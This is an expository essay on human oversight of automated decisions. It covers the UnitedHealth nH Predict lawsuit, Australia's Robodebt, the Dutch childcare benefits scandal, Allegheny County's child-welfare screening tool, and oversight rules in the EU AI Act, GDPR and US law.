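A lawsuit against UnitedHealth concerns targets and discipline more than speed. UnitedHealth's insurance arm, UnitedHealthcare, is the largest seller of Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded health plans that private insurers run for older Americans. A subsidiary, naviHealth, built nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. It does so by comparing the patient with about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article critical of the insurer in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

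The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to refuse care. They also claim that the company set targets to keep employees from deviating from the program's predictions (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). The original complaint alleged that the company disciplined and fired employees who did not follow the program, regardless of whether patients needed more care (Star Tribune, *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in federal*). The complaint took this from an investigation by the news site STAT. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT reported that internal documents set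 a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected number of days.

One per cent of a 19-day stay is less than five hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left staff almost no room to consider how that patient was recovering. If it applied to an average, staff could let one patient stay two days longer, but other patients would then have to leave earlier.

UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides anything. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes it as a tool for planning care. The memorandum says naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot tell whether a stay is medically necessary, one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, reviews the patient's information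 and decides. A company spokesperson also told Becker's Payer Issues that physicians, "not AI", make these decisions (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

The two accounts could both be true. UnitedHealth's explanation concerns who has the authority to deny care, while the allegations about targets concern the pressure on those people. A physician could sign every denial and still work under a target that they would risk missing if they disagreed with the program. A coordinator who is allowed to approve longer stays also has little freedom to do so if each approval counts against them at the next performance review. The patients' case would be much weaker if the records showed that staff often extended stays beyond the program's prediction without consequence.

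Some of those records should now reach the plaintiffs. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let two contract claims proceed. UnitedHealthcare had said in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the question is whether it kept that promise.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over records of how it had evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors, as well as documents from its internal AI review board. The plaintiffs did not get the program's source code. The court expressly did not decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

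The order also mentions a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding does not separate the effect of the program from the effect of handing the reviews to a new company.

The program's true error rate may be far below the often-repeated 90%. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the lawsuit bases this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 20 out of 10,000 patients would appeal and 18 would win. Nobody knows how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

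The newsletter also cites a federal investigation of appealed denials of skilled nursing care across the industry. Insurers reversed 97% of the denials that naviHealth had processed, compared with about 95% overall. A high reversal rate is therefore not specific to nH Predict, but it reflects poorly on reviews across the industry.

The case is still a long way from a verdict. UnitedHealth Group denies nearly all of the allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. It also notes that the court has not certified a class, so the case does not yet formally cover anyone beyond the named plaintiffs. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. At a hearing on 1 September,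 she gave their experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, according to the *Minute Entry* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota.

### Accountability sinks

The writer Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which people affected by a decision cannot reach anyone with the power to change it. For example, a patient might phone an insurer about a rejected claim. The person who answers can read out the reason for the rejection but may truthfully say that they cannot change it. The doctor who signed the rejection never saw the file and does not take calls. The software's developer may truthfully say that the insurer chose the rules.

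Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose claim Dopke rejected, came close to this situation. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed his vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

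So someone in the system could change the decision, but van Terheyden needed medical knowledge and a good deal of persistence to reach them. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal after a PXDX rejection. The right to appeal doesn't help patients who pay a small bill because appealing is too much trouble.

In an accountability sink, nobody the patient can reach can change the decision, whereas a liability sink is a clinician who is held liable for something they could not control. Doctors at Cigna and UnitedHealth signed the rejections, but the plaintiffs sued the companies, so there is little sign that the insurers' doctors are becoming liability sinks.

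If a hospital nurse must follow a sepsis alert unless a doctor approves an override, and no doctor is free, nobody nearby can stop the protocol for a patient who objects. The patient's only option is to refuse treatment altogether. If the patient is treated and harmed, the patient's lawyer will find the nurse named in the notes, even though the nurse had no authority to override the alert alone.

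A remedy for one problem can therefore worsen the other. A hospital might answer complaints about faceless decisions by naming a nurse as the person responsible for each alert. If the nurse cannot also change what happens, the patient gains only someone to be angry with. The nurse needs either the power to stop the protocol or the direct phone number of someone who can. A later section discusses California's law on who may make such decisions for insurers.

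### Restricting choices for safety

Employers sometimes limit people's choices for a better reason than cost, such as blocking extreme doses to protect patients. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how such limits affect the person in charge's sense of responsibility.

The 274 participants, recruited online, watched ten videos from a self-flying delivery drone. In each, something went wrong, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving different groups with six, four, two or one. It never greyed out the correct action in the first nine videos. In the last video, every action led to a crash, and the participants then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that they had been responsible for it.

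Participants with a single available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. These ratings did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions. Ratings of the developer's responsibility stayed much the same across all four groups. According to the paper's abstract, so did ratings of the AI's responsibility, but the results section includes a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. It is therefore unclear whether participants shifted any blame to the AI.

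In this task, restricting people's actions improved safety only when it left them no choice. The group with one action made better and faster decisions in the first nine videos. The groups with two or four actions were not measurably more accurate than the group with all six.

Faas and colleagues see a dilemma in restricting what the person in charge of an automated system can do. Restrictions can prevent accidents, but employers put that person in charge partly so that somebody is really responsible for what the system does. A person with no meaningful choice is responsible in name only and may become a scapegoat. The option to reject every action did not solve this, as participants used it in fewer than 2% of decisions. It could not have saved the drone, so Faas and colleagues call it a "pseudo-choice".

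Every action in the last video led to a crash, so participants with six actions had no more power to prevent it than those with one, yet they felt more responsible. People seem to judge their responsibility partly by how many options they can see. An employer could exploit this by adding options that make no difference, and staff would then blame themselves for outcomes they could not have changed. The study does not discuss this risk.

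The experiment has limits. The participants were not experts, no real drone crashed, and they rated only their own responsibility. A patient's family or a jury might not consider how many options were available. The AI was also perfectly accurate until the last video, which made the case for restricting people's choices look stronger than it would on a ward. If software removes the right option and leaves a wrong one, a person who can choose only from what remains cannot correct the error.

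The dilemma is least troublesome where some options are dangerous for everybody. A hospital can block doses that no patient should receive and let doctors choose among the rest, so they still have a real decision to answer for. If the software does better than the doctors on some of the remaining choices, the hospital may be right to let the software make those too, but the hospital should then stop asking the junior doctor to sign those orders.

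## Public officials acting on automated assessments in Australia, the Netherlands and the United States

Hospitals and insurers answer mostly to regulators and courts for how they use software. Public officials also answer to ministers, who answer to parliament and voters. This political accountability could in principle stop a harmful system when nobody inside the department is willing or able to. The table compares three cases: Australia's Robodebt scheme, the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

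| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Allegheny County |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software produced | A debt, calculated from average income | A risk score that selected applications for review | A risk score from 1 to 20, sometimes with a flag to investigate |
| Who could check it | Mainly the person who supposedly owed the money | A civil servant who did not know the reasons for the score | A call screener with access to the family's records |
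| Who could stop it | Senior officials and ministers; tribunals, one debt at a time | The civil servant for one file; the tax authority and ministers for the policy | The screener, sometimes with a supervisor's approval |
| Who answered afterwards | Ministers and officials, at a royal commission | The whole cabinet, which resigned | The county, which disclosed a fault |

### Robodebt and income averaging

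The Australian government ran a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. It compared the income people had reported each fortnight while on benefits with the yearly income their employers had reported to the tax office.

Suppose a casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and nothing for the other 13. She reports this correctly and claims benefits only while she has no income. Her employer reports paying her A$26,000 that year. The software divides this by 26 and allocates A$1,000 to every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight, she would seem to owe A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200. The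 department could add a 10% penalty.

If the employer had given the dates she worked, the software would have spread the A$26,000 over the correct 13 fortnights. But employers only had to name the financial year. Australian law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight, so that support reached them when they needed it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how such a method came into use. According to its overview, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the same two sets of figures for years. Previously, a mismatch only prompted an officer to look at the file. The officer contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files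 a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment.

Under Robodebt, the department planned to process 866,857 mismatches from three financial years, about 14 times as many a year as before. It could do this cheaply only by leaving out most of the officers' work. It asked recipients to explain the mismatch online, and averaged their income if they did not reply or could not prove the figure wrong. Some had to account for wages from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

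Many recipients never had a real chance to check the calculation. In trials in 2015, only about 40% contacted the department, and some letters went to old addresses. Others followed the letter's instructions and confirmed online that the yearly total was correct, but the department did not warn them that it would then average that total. The letters deliberately omitted the compliance division's phone number, and compliance officers had instructions to send people back to the website, so for many recipients the process was an accountability sink.

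### Staff objections and legal advice

Some staff recognised the problem and raised it. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the department's compliance branch, expressed reservations in 2014 about the lack of testing (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In January 2017 the department's head, Kathryn Campbell, told staff by email that there had "been no changes to how we assess income or calculate and recover debt". The Canberra Times reports that a frontline worker named Taylor knew this was wrong and replied that Campbell was being misled.

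Taylor challenged the most senior person in her department in writing, despite the authority gradient that keeps juniors quiet, but her objection did not stop the scheme. A nurse who questions a dose can hold it until someone replies, whereas a frontline official who questioned averaging could not put the debts on hold. Other public servants told the Royal Commission that they had felt silenced, and some left.

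The lawyers had a better chance of stopping the scheme, because their objection applied to every debt. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not comply with the law. A paper to ministers in February 2015 therefore said the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, signed it on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes.

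Eleven days later, a draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging, and falsely said that the department would not change how it assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March. Holmes did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer relied on averaging.

Outside checks also failed to stop Robodebt. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that tribunals rejected income averaging in many individual cases. The scheme still continued until 2019. Cancelling one person's debt did not change the rule that produced it, so the department could accept each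 loss and keep sending letters. The Royal Commission later recommended that officials publish tribunal decisions that raise important legal questions.

The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, one of its victims, brought a Federal Court test case and the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. That is roughly A$4,000 each. The Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

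In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt that relied on averaging to zero. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised (APRA 2024, a summary by Australia's financial regulator). The government promised to refund the money it had collected. A refund corrects the false debt in the example above, but it can't undo a resulting eviction or breakdown.

### Who answered for Robodebt

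Holmes referred several people to other bodies for investigation, in a chapter that stayed sealed for nearly two and a half years, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*. The bodies applied different standards and reached different results.

The public service commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, examined whether officials had broken their employment rules. The New Daily (2024) reported that he found 12 breaches by Campbell and 13 by Leon, who succeeded her in September 2017. Campbell's breaches included failing to seek legal advice, failing to respond adequately to whistleblowers, and creating a culture that kept people from scrutinising the scheme. He also found that she had caused averaging to resume in August 2017 when she knew, or should have known, that the resulting debts could be wrong.

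The National Anti-Corruption Commission received six of the referrals. In June 2024 it declined to investigate, saying that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, according to The New Daily. It eventually opened an investigation in April 2025 and found out a good deal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

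- Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, deliberately misled officials at Social Services in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging. The commission was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that no legislation was needed.
- Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. She left the 2014 legal advice out of one reply and in another claimed that the plan had changed since that advice.

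The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Campbell and Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the commission blamed shortcomings in the departments for Morrison's failure to realise that the advice he received was misleading. That explanation answers the charge of corruption, but Morrison had signed a paper saying that the scheme needed new legislation, so he had a reason to ask why it no longer did.

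Campbell could be found to have broken employment rules without being found corrupt, because an official can break those rules through carelessness, while the corruption findings against Withnell and Wilson depended on dishonesty. In both the employment and corruption findings, investigators judged each official by their own actions, which Bovens considers the fairest approach when many people contribute to a decision.

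Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face prosecution as a result of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission would have considered it appropriate to refer both to prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence, but a criminal court cannot legally use what they told the commission's investigators. Withnell, for example, admitted that he had always known the plan involved averaging. The commission thought a reasonable doubt would remain without such admissions.

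This rule is justified because people who must answer an investigator's questions would otherwise have to help convict themselves. But it means a forum can be very good at obtaining an explanation and still be unable to produce the consequence many victims want. Felicity de Somerville, a Melbourne mother who had A$11,500 taken from her bank account without warning, found the lack of charges unsurprising, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026).

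### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia's Robodebt scheme had little human review. In the Netherlands, civil servants reviewed the applications that software selected, but had to do so without knowing why it had selected them.

The Dutch government reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes. The tax authority pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so some parents always have money to return. In 2013 the authority introduced a "risk classification model" to find applications that might be wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the model, relying mainly on Dutch parliamentary documents and an investigation by the country's data protection regulator.

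The developers built the model by comparing past applications that officials had classed as correct or incorrect. The model scored each new application by adding up weighted points for several dozen risk factors, including not having Dutch citizenship. The tax authority automatically approved low-scoring applications and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant for review. The government told Amnesty that using citizenship did not amount to using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty disagreed because a model that scores citizens and non-citizens differently distinguishes by nationality, even if it treats all foreign nationalities alike.

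The civil servant saw that the risk score was high but not which factors had raised it. If a score was high partly because a parent was not Dutch, the civil servant could not discount that factor. They could only search the file for something wrong. Since the authority treated even a missing signature as serious, a diligent civil servant could probably find a fault in many honest applications, and the fault would then seem to confirm the score. When parents asked which information was wrong or missing, the authority consistently refused to explain.

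Training the model on past decisions could also have reinforced old prejudices. If officials had previously checked foreign parents more often, they would have found more of those parents' mistakes, and the model could have overestimated how often foreign parents made them. It is unclear from the available account how much this affected the scores.

### What the model did and what the law did

The model selected which parents officials investigated, but it did not set the amount a parent had to repay. The tax authority could reclaim a family's entire benefit because of a missing signature or because the parents had not paid all of their own share. If childcare cost €10,000, the government paid €9,600 and the parents paid €350 of the remaining €400, the authority could demand all €9,600 back over the missing €50. Poorer parents received more help with their costs, so the same mistake left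 them with a larger debt.

If an official had labelled parents as fraudsters, a debt of more than €3,000 was enough to add a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and nobody checked whether it was true. The finding prevented the parents from repaying in instalments, and some families lost their homes. The authority also had a reason to pursue weak cases, because it had to recover enough money from supposed fraudsters to pay for its fraud detection.

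Chermaine Leysner's case shows that much of this could happen without the model. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* reports that the authority demanded more than €100,000 from her when she was a student with three children under six. The letter arrived in 2012, the year before the model came into use. Her ordeal lasted nine years, during which she suffered from depression and burnout.

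Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, at most 2.5% of whom had been part of the original alert.

Still, the model itself caused harm. It made parents without Dutch citizenship more likely to be investigated, and the authority suspended benefits as soon as the model selected someone, before anyone had found an error. Under milder laws, a selected family would have faced an unfair delay and perhaps a small correction, but under the existing laws officials would have ruined other families even without the model, though perhaps fewer if they had to choose each file by hand. Banning such models would therefore have prevented only part of the scandal. Amnesty itself does not attribute all the harm to discrimination or to the model.

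Four Dutch government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. The problem drew public attention in 2018, but parliament did not appoint a committee to investigate until July 2020. In December the committee called the injustice unprecedented, and in January 2021 the entire cabinet resigned.

The Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received at least that much. Others faced waiting years because the procedure was so complicated. Amnesty also objected that the scheme offered nothing specifically for discrimination.

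The resignation was a serious political consequence, but it fell on the ministers collectively. Bovens's objection to treating every member as answerable for the whole applies here, because ministers who had nothing to do with childcare resigned along with those who did. The consequence was also less severe than it might seem, since Dutch ministers stay on as caretakers until a new cabinet takes over, and these ministers were still answering Amnesty's letters in September 2021. Public prosecutors had decided in January of that year not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority, according to a newspaper report that Amnesty cites.

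### Allegheny County's screening tool

When someone in Allegheny County reports possible child abuse or neglect, a county hotline worker decides whether to send the case for investigation. Since August 2016 workers have used a program called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. It uses public records on everyone in the case, including any previous contact with child welfare, the courts or mental health services. For each child it estimates the chance of another report and the chance that the county will later remove the child from home. The worker sees one score from 1 to 20, based on the highest estimate for any child. If the removal score is 18 or more, the program labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, but the worker can still decline to investigate if a supervisor agrees.

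After the launch, the county discovered that some database searches had wrongly returned zeros, so the program had calculated some scores as if parts of a family's history did not exist. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study how workers respond to wrong scores in real cases, where researchers could not ethically introduce errors on purpose. They recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the launch, excluding cases that the law required the county to investigate.

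Workers did pay attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones. Among cases with a correct removal score of at least 18, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers also used their own judgment when responding to the screen. They investigated 66% of the cases that it labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that it labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range, which suggests that the workers had good reasons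 for their choices.

The result for mistaken labels is less impressive than it first appears, because workers still sent more than half of the mislabelled families for investigation, which is frightening even if it finds nothing. Some of these decisions were probably right, though, since a label counted as mistaken if the correct score was below 18, and a family with a correct score of 17 might well have needed a visit.

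De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the workers did better than many of the clinicians described earlier:

- *Other information.* Workers heard the call and could open the original records. If a faulty search had turned five earlier reports into zero, the worker could still see all five.
- *Discretion.* The score was one consideration among several, and the county did not expect workers to follow it every time.
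- *Experience.* They had all learned to make these decisions without a score. Workers who joined later might not do as well.

The supervisors' role is harder to determine. Having to ask for approval discourages a worker from overriding the tool, yet workers overrode a third of the mandatory labels. Discussing the case with a supervisor may also improve the decision. The researchers could not vary any of these conditions, so nobody knows which mattered most. The study also does not show that workers recognised the fault. They may have formed their own opinions from the correct records, which would have protected families equally well.

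Workers could also get around this fault unusually easily, because the information missing from the score was on their screens. They would have found it harder to correct a flaw in the model itself, such as the use of spending to represent illness in the American health program described earlier. The study is therefore good evidence that people can catch some errors under favourable conditions, but it only weakly answers the public policy researcher Ben Green's broader criticism of human oversight, which the next section discusses.

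Other criticisms concern the tool's purpose and its data. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms used within the U.S. Child Welfare* (2020), published a month after the Allegheny study, describes research in which members of affected communities feared that such tools would perpetuate bias and miss the context of a family's life. It also found that the factors child-welfare algorithms use differ considerably from those that child-welfare researchers consider important.

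De-Arteaga and colleagues checked for bias in how workers treated families with similar scores. The tool's arrival slightly reduced the share of reports about Black children that workers investigated and slightly increased the share for white children. Among families with a correct removal score of at least 18, workers were no more likely to investigate those from poor neighbourhoods than others. These results don't show whether the scores themselves were fair. A family that relies on public services leaves more records than one that pays for private help, and could get a higher score for that reason.

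### What political accountability added, and how late

In Australia, political accountability mainly revealed the truth about Robodebt. The Royal Commission heard 115 witnesses and obtained more than 958,000 documents, including the legal advice that Wilson had left out of her department's first reply to the Ombudsman. But it began in August 2022, nearly three years after the scheme had ended, and only because voters had replaced the government that May. A government has much less reason to investigate itself than to investigate its predecessor. The findings of corruption came in March 2026, 11 years after Withnell misled his colleagues. A test case and a legal opinion, rather than Parliament or the voters, stopped Robodebt almost five years after government lawyers first warned about it.

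Dutch politicians acted sooner after the scandal became public, and the committee's report brought down a government within weeks. This forced the state to admit that it had wronged the parents, which years of individual complaints had not achieved. Concern about the practice continued, and Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) described another discriminatory algorithm, this one at DUO, the Dutch student finance agency.

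In Allegheny County, political accountability played a much smaller part. The county fixed the fault and let researchers publish what had happened, which De-Arteaga and colleagues praise as unusual. The public learned the details only in 2020, more than three years after the tool's launch. By then, workers had prevented some of the harm because they could disagree with a score soon after receiving the caller's report.

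Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations would give Australian officials a similar chance to intervene early. Cabinet would see any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation, managers would have to respond to frontline staff, and a public body would audit automated decisions. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Holmes warned that even good reforms would depend on the will of the government of the day, because ministers set the culture in which officials decide whether to object.

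## Laws that require a qualified person with power to override

Frontline staff who notice a mistake can do more about it if the law gives someone nearby the power to overrule the software. Several recent laws are meant to ensure that a competent person has this power, but most do not specify how much time that person needs to use it.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and systems used to decide who receives public benefits. Article 14 covers the company that supplies such a system (the provider), and Article 26 covers the organisation that uses it (the deployer), such as a hospital.

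Under *Article 14* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's official text as of July 2026, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation. They must also be able to stop the system safely. Oversight is meant to address the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these as risk management, data governance, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

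The provider must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy this requirement, but the doctors described earlier were less accurate when given bad advice, even after 20 hours of training in AI.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It must monitor the system and suspend it if it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights. It must also keep the system's automatic logs, where it controls them, for at least six months. Patients often sue years after an injury, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period might have none left to show a court.

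Neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a hospital can decide how many alerts one doctor handles in a night. An inspector could argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but the text does not settle the point.

The Act also lets the deployer choose the overseer. A hospital could give the job to the consultant and still forbid nurses to override an alert. This arrangement would help Melissa Beebe, the cancer nurse who needed a doctor's permission to override a sepsis alert, only if she could reach the consultant.

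The strictest rule in Article 14 covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The EU or a member state can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. The breast-screening studies suggested that separate checks help most when the two people don't see each other's answers, but both would still be checking a match proposed by the same software.

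Job descriptions and training certificates could show an inspector that a hospital has appointed somebody. The software's logs would be more informative than these documents if they recorded how long each recommendation stayed on the screen and how often staff rejected one. If staff had not used the override button for a year, the inspector would have good reason to ask why, though the software might have been right each time.

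Inspectors cannot enforce these duties yet, because an amendment known as the AI Omnibus came into force six days before they were due to apply and postponed them. The National Law Review reports that the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, is 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the date for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

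The duties may never apply directly to medical devices. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Omnibus deal kept AI devices in the high-risk category but left their overlap with the EU's device laws for a separate reform. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, says that under the European Commission's proposal for that reform, the high-risk requirements in Chapter III of the Act, which contains Articles 14 and 26, would no longer apply directly to these devices. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health-law centre at Harvard, warned that AI-specific safeguards would then no longer apply systematically unless the Commission reintroduced them.

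The European Parliament's health committee backed removing the duplicated requirements on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. It also wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices, according to the Romanian news report *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, from Calea Europeana. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiating the final text with member states. If a European hospital used the sepsis software in the ward example, the software might therefore come under oversight rules that have not yet been written.

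### Automated decisions and the *SCHUFA* ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result.

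European data protection authorities have partly closed the loophole that the word "solely" seems to create. Under their guidelines, an organisation cannot rely on an employee who just clicks "approve" on every case. The authorities expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her credit score. The agency explained its method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that the lender made the decision.

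The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the refusal had counted as the decision, the applicant could not have gotten an explanation from anyone, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and the rule would not have covered SCHUFA.

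The *SCHUFA* ruling matters well beyond credit because its test is what people do with a score rather than who signs the decision. The Dutch tax authority suspended childcare benefits as soon as its model selected a parent. That practice would be hard to defend under *SCHUFA*, even though a civil servant later reviewed every selected file.

The court did not say how closely a user must follow a score before it counts as the decision. A regulator could start with the share of scores that staff follow, but 98% could mean either that the scores are excellent or that nobody checks them. The regulator could help distinguish the two by comparing how often staff reject scores later found to be wrong with how often they reject correct ones. In Allegheny County, hotline workers declined to investigate about a third of the cases that the tool labelled mandatory, so its score would be less likely to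 count as the decision.

Article 22 also covers some systems that the AI Act probably doesn't. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which describes Robodebt's income averaging well. The GDPR has no such exclusion. A European version of Robodebt could therefore fall outside the Act's requirement for a trained overseer, but the people affected could still contest its automated decisions under Article 22.

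### American rules

In the United States, the FDA exempts decision support software only if a professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations. This test applies to the software, not the person using it. Its purpose, stated in the underlying 2016 statute, is to keep the professional from relying primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient. The FDA kept the test when it revised its guidance in January 2026.

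The FDA regulates a program that fails the test as a medical device rather than banning it. A company that believes its program passes can usually sell it without submitting it to the agency, so often nobody outside the company has checked whether doctors can follow the reasons it displays. The company could check this by giving doctors some cases in which the basis for the advice is visibly flawed, such as a drug dose calculated from an out-of-date kidney test, and counting how many notice within the time they would have at work.

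Even a good result would show only that doctors are able to review the basis, and the exemption does not require a hospital to make sure that they review it.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make those decisions, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Regulators can inspect the software. Insurers can still let software approve claims by itself, which gives reviewers more time for decisions that could leave a patient without care.

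SB 1120 specifies what a reviewer must consider, but not how long the review must take. If ProPublica's account is accurate, Cigna's doctors could not have met that requirement, because they never opened the files. A regulator could check compliance by comparing the length of each file with the time the reviewer had it open. Arizona passed a similar law in 2025 that requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial made on medical grounds, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

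Targets that press reviewers to agree with the software are harder to police. A reviewer under the kind of pressure alleged at UnitedHealth could meet every requirement of SB 1120 and still be afraid to disagree. An inspector would need records of how the insurer assesses and pays its reviewers, the kind that the court in Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over.

Other state rules mainly determine who is responsible. Healthcare lawyer Dan Silverboard, interviewed in *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), says that several states, through statutes or their medical boards, make a medical professional ultimately responsible for approving or rejecting AI recommendations. Texas clinicians who use AI to document patient encounters must verify that the record is accurate. Silverboard advises doctors to note whether they used AI, whether they followed its recommendation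 and why. He thinks one of the two main risks of these tools is that clinicians will simply sign off on whatever the software produces.

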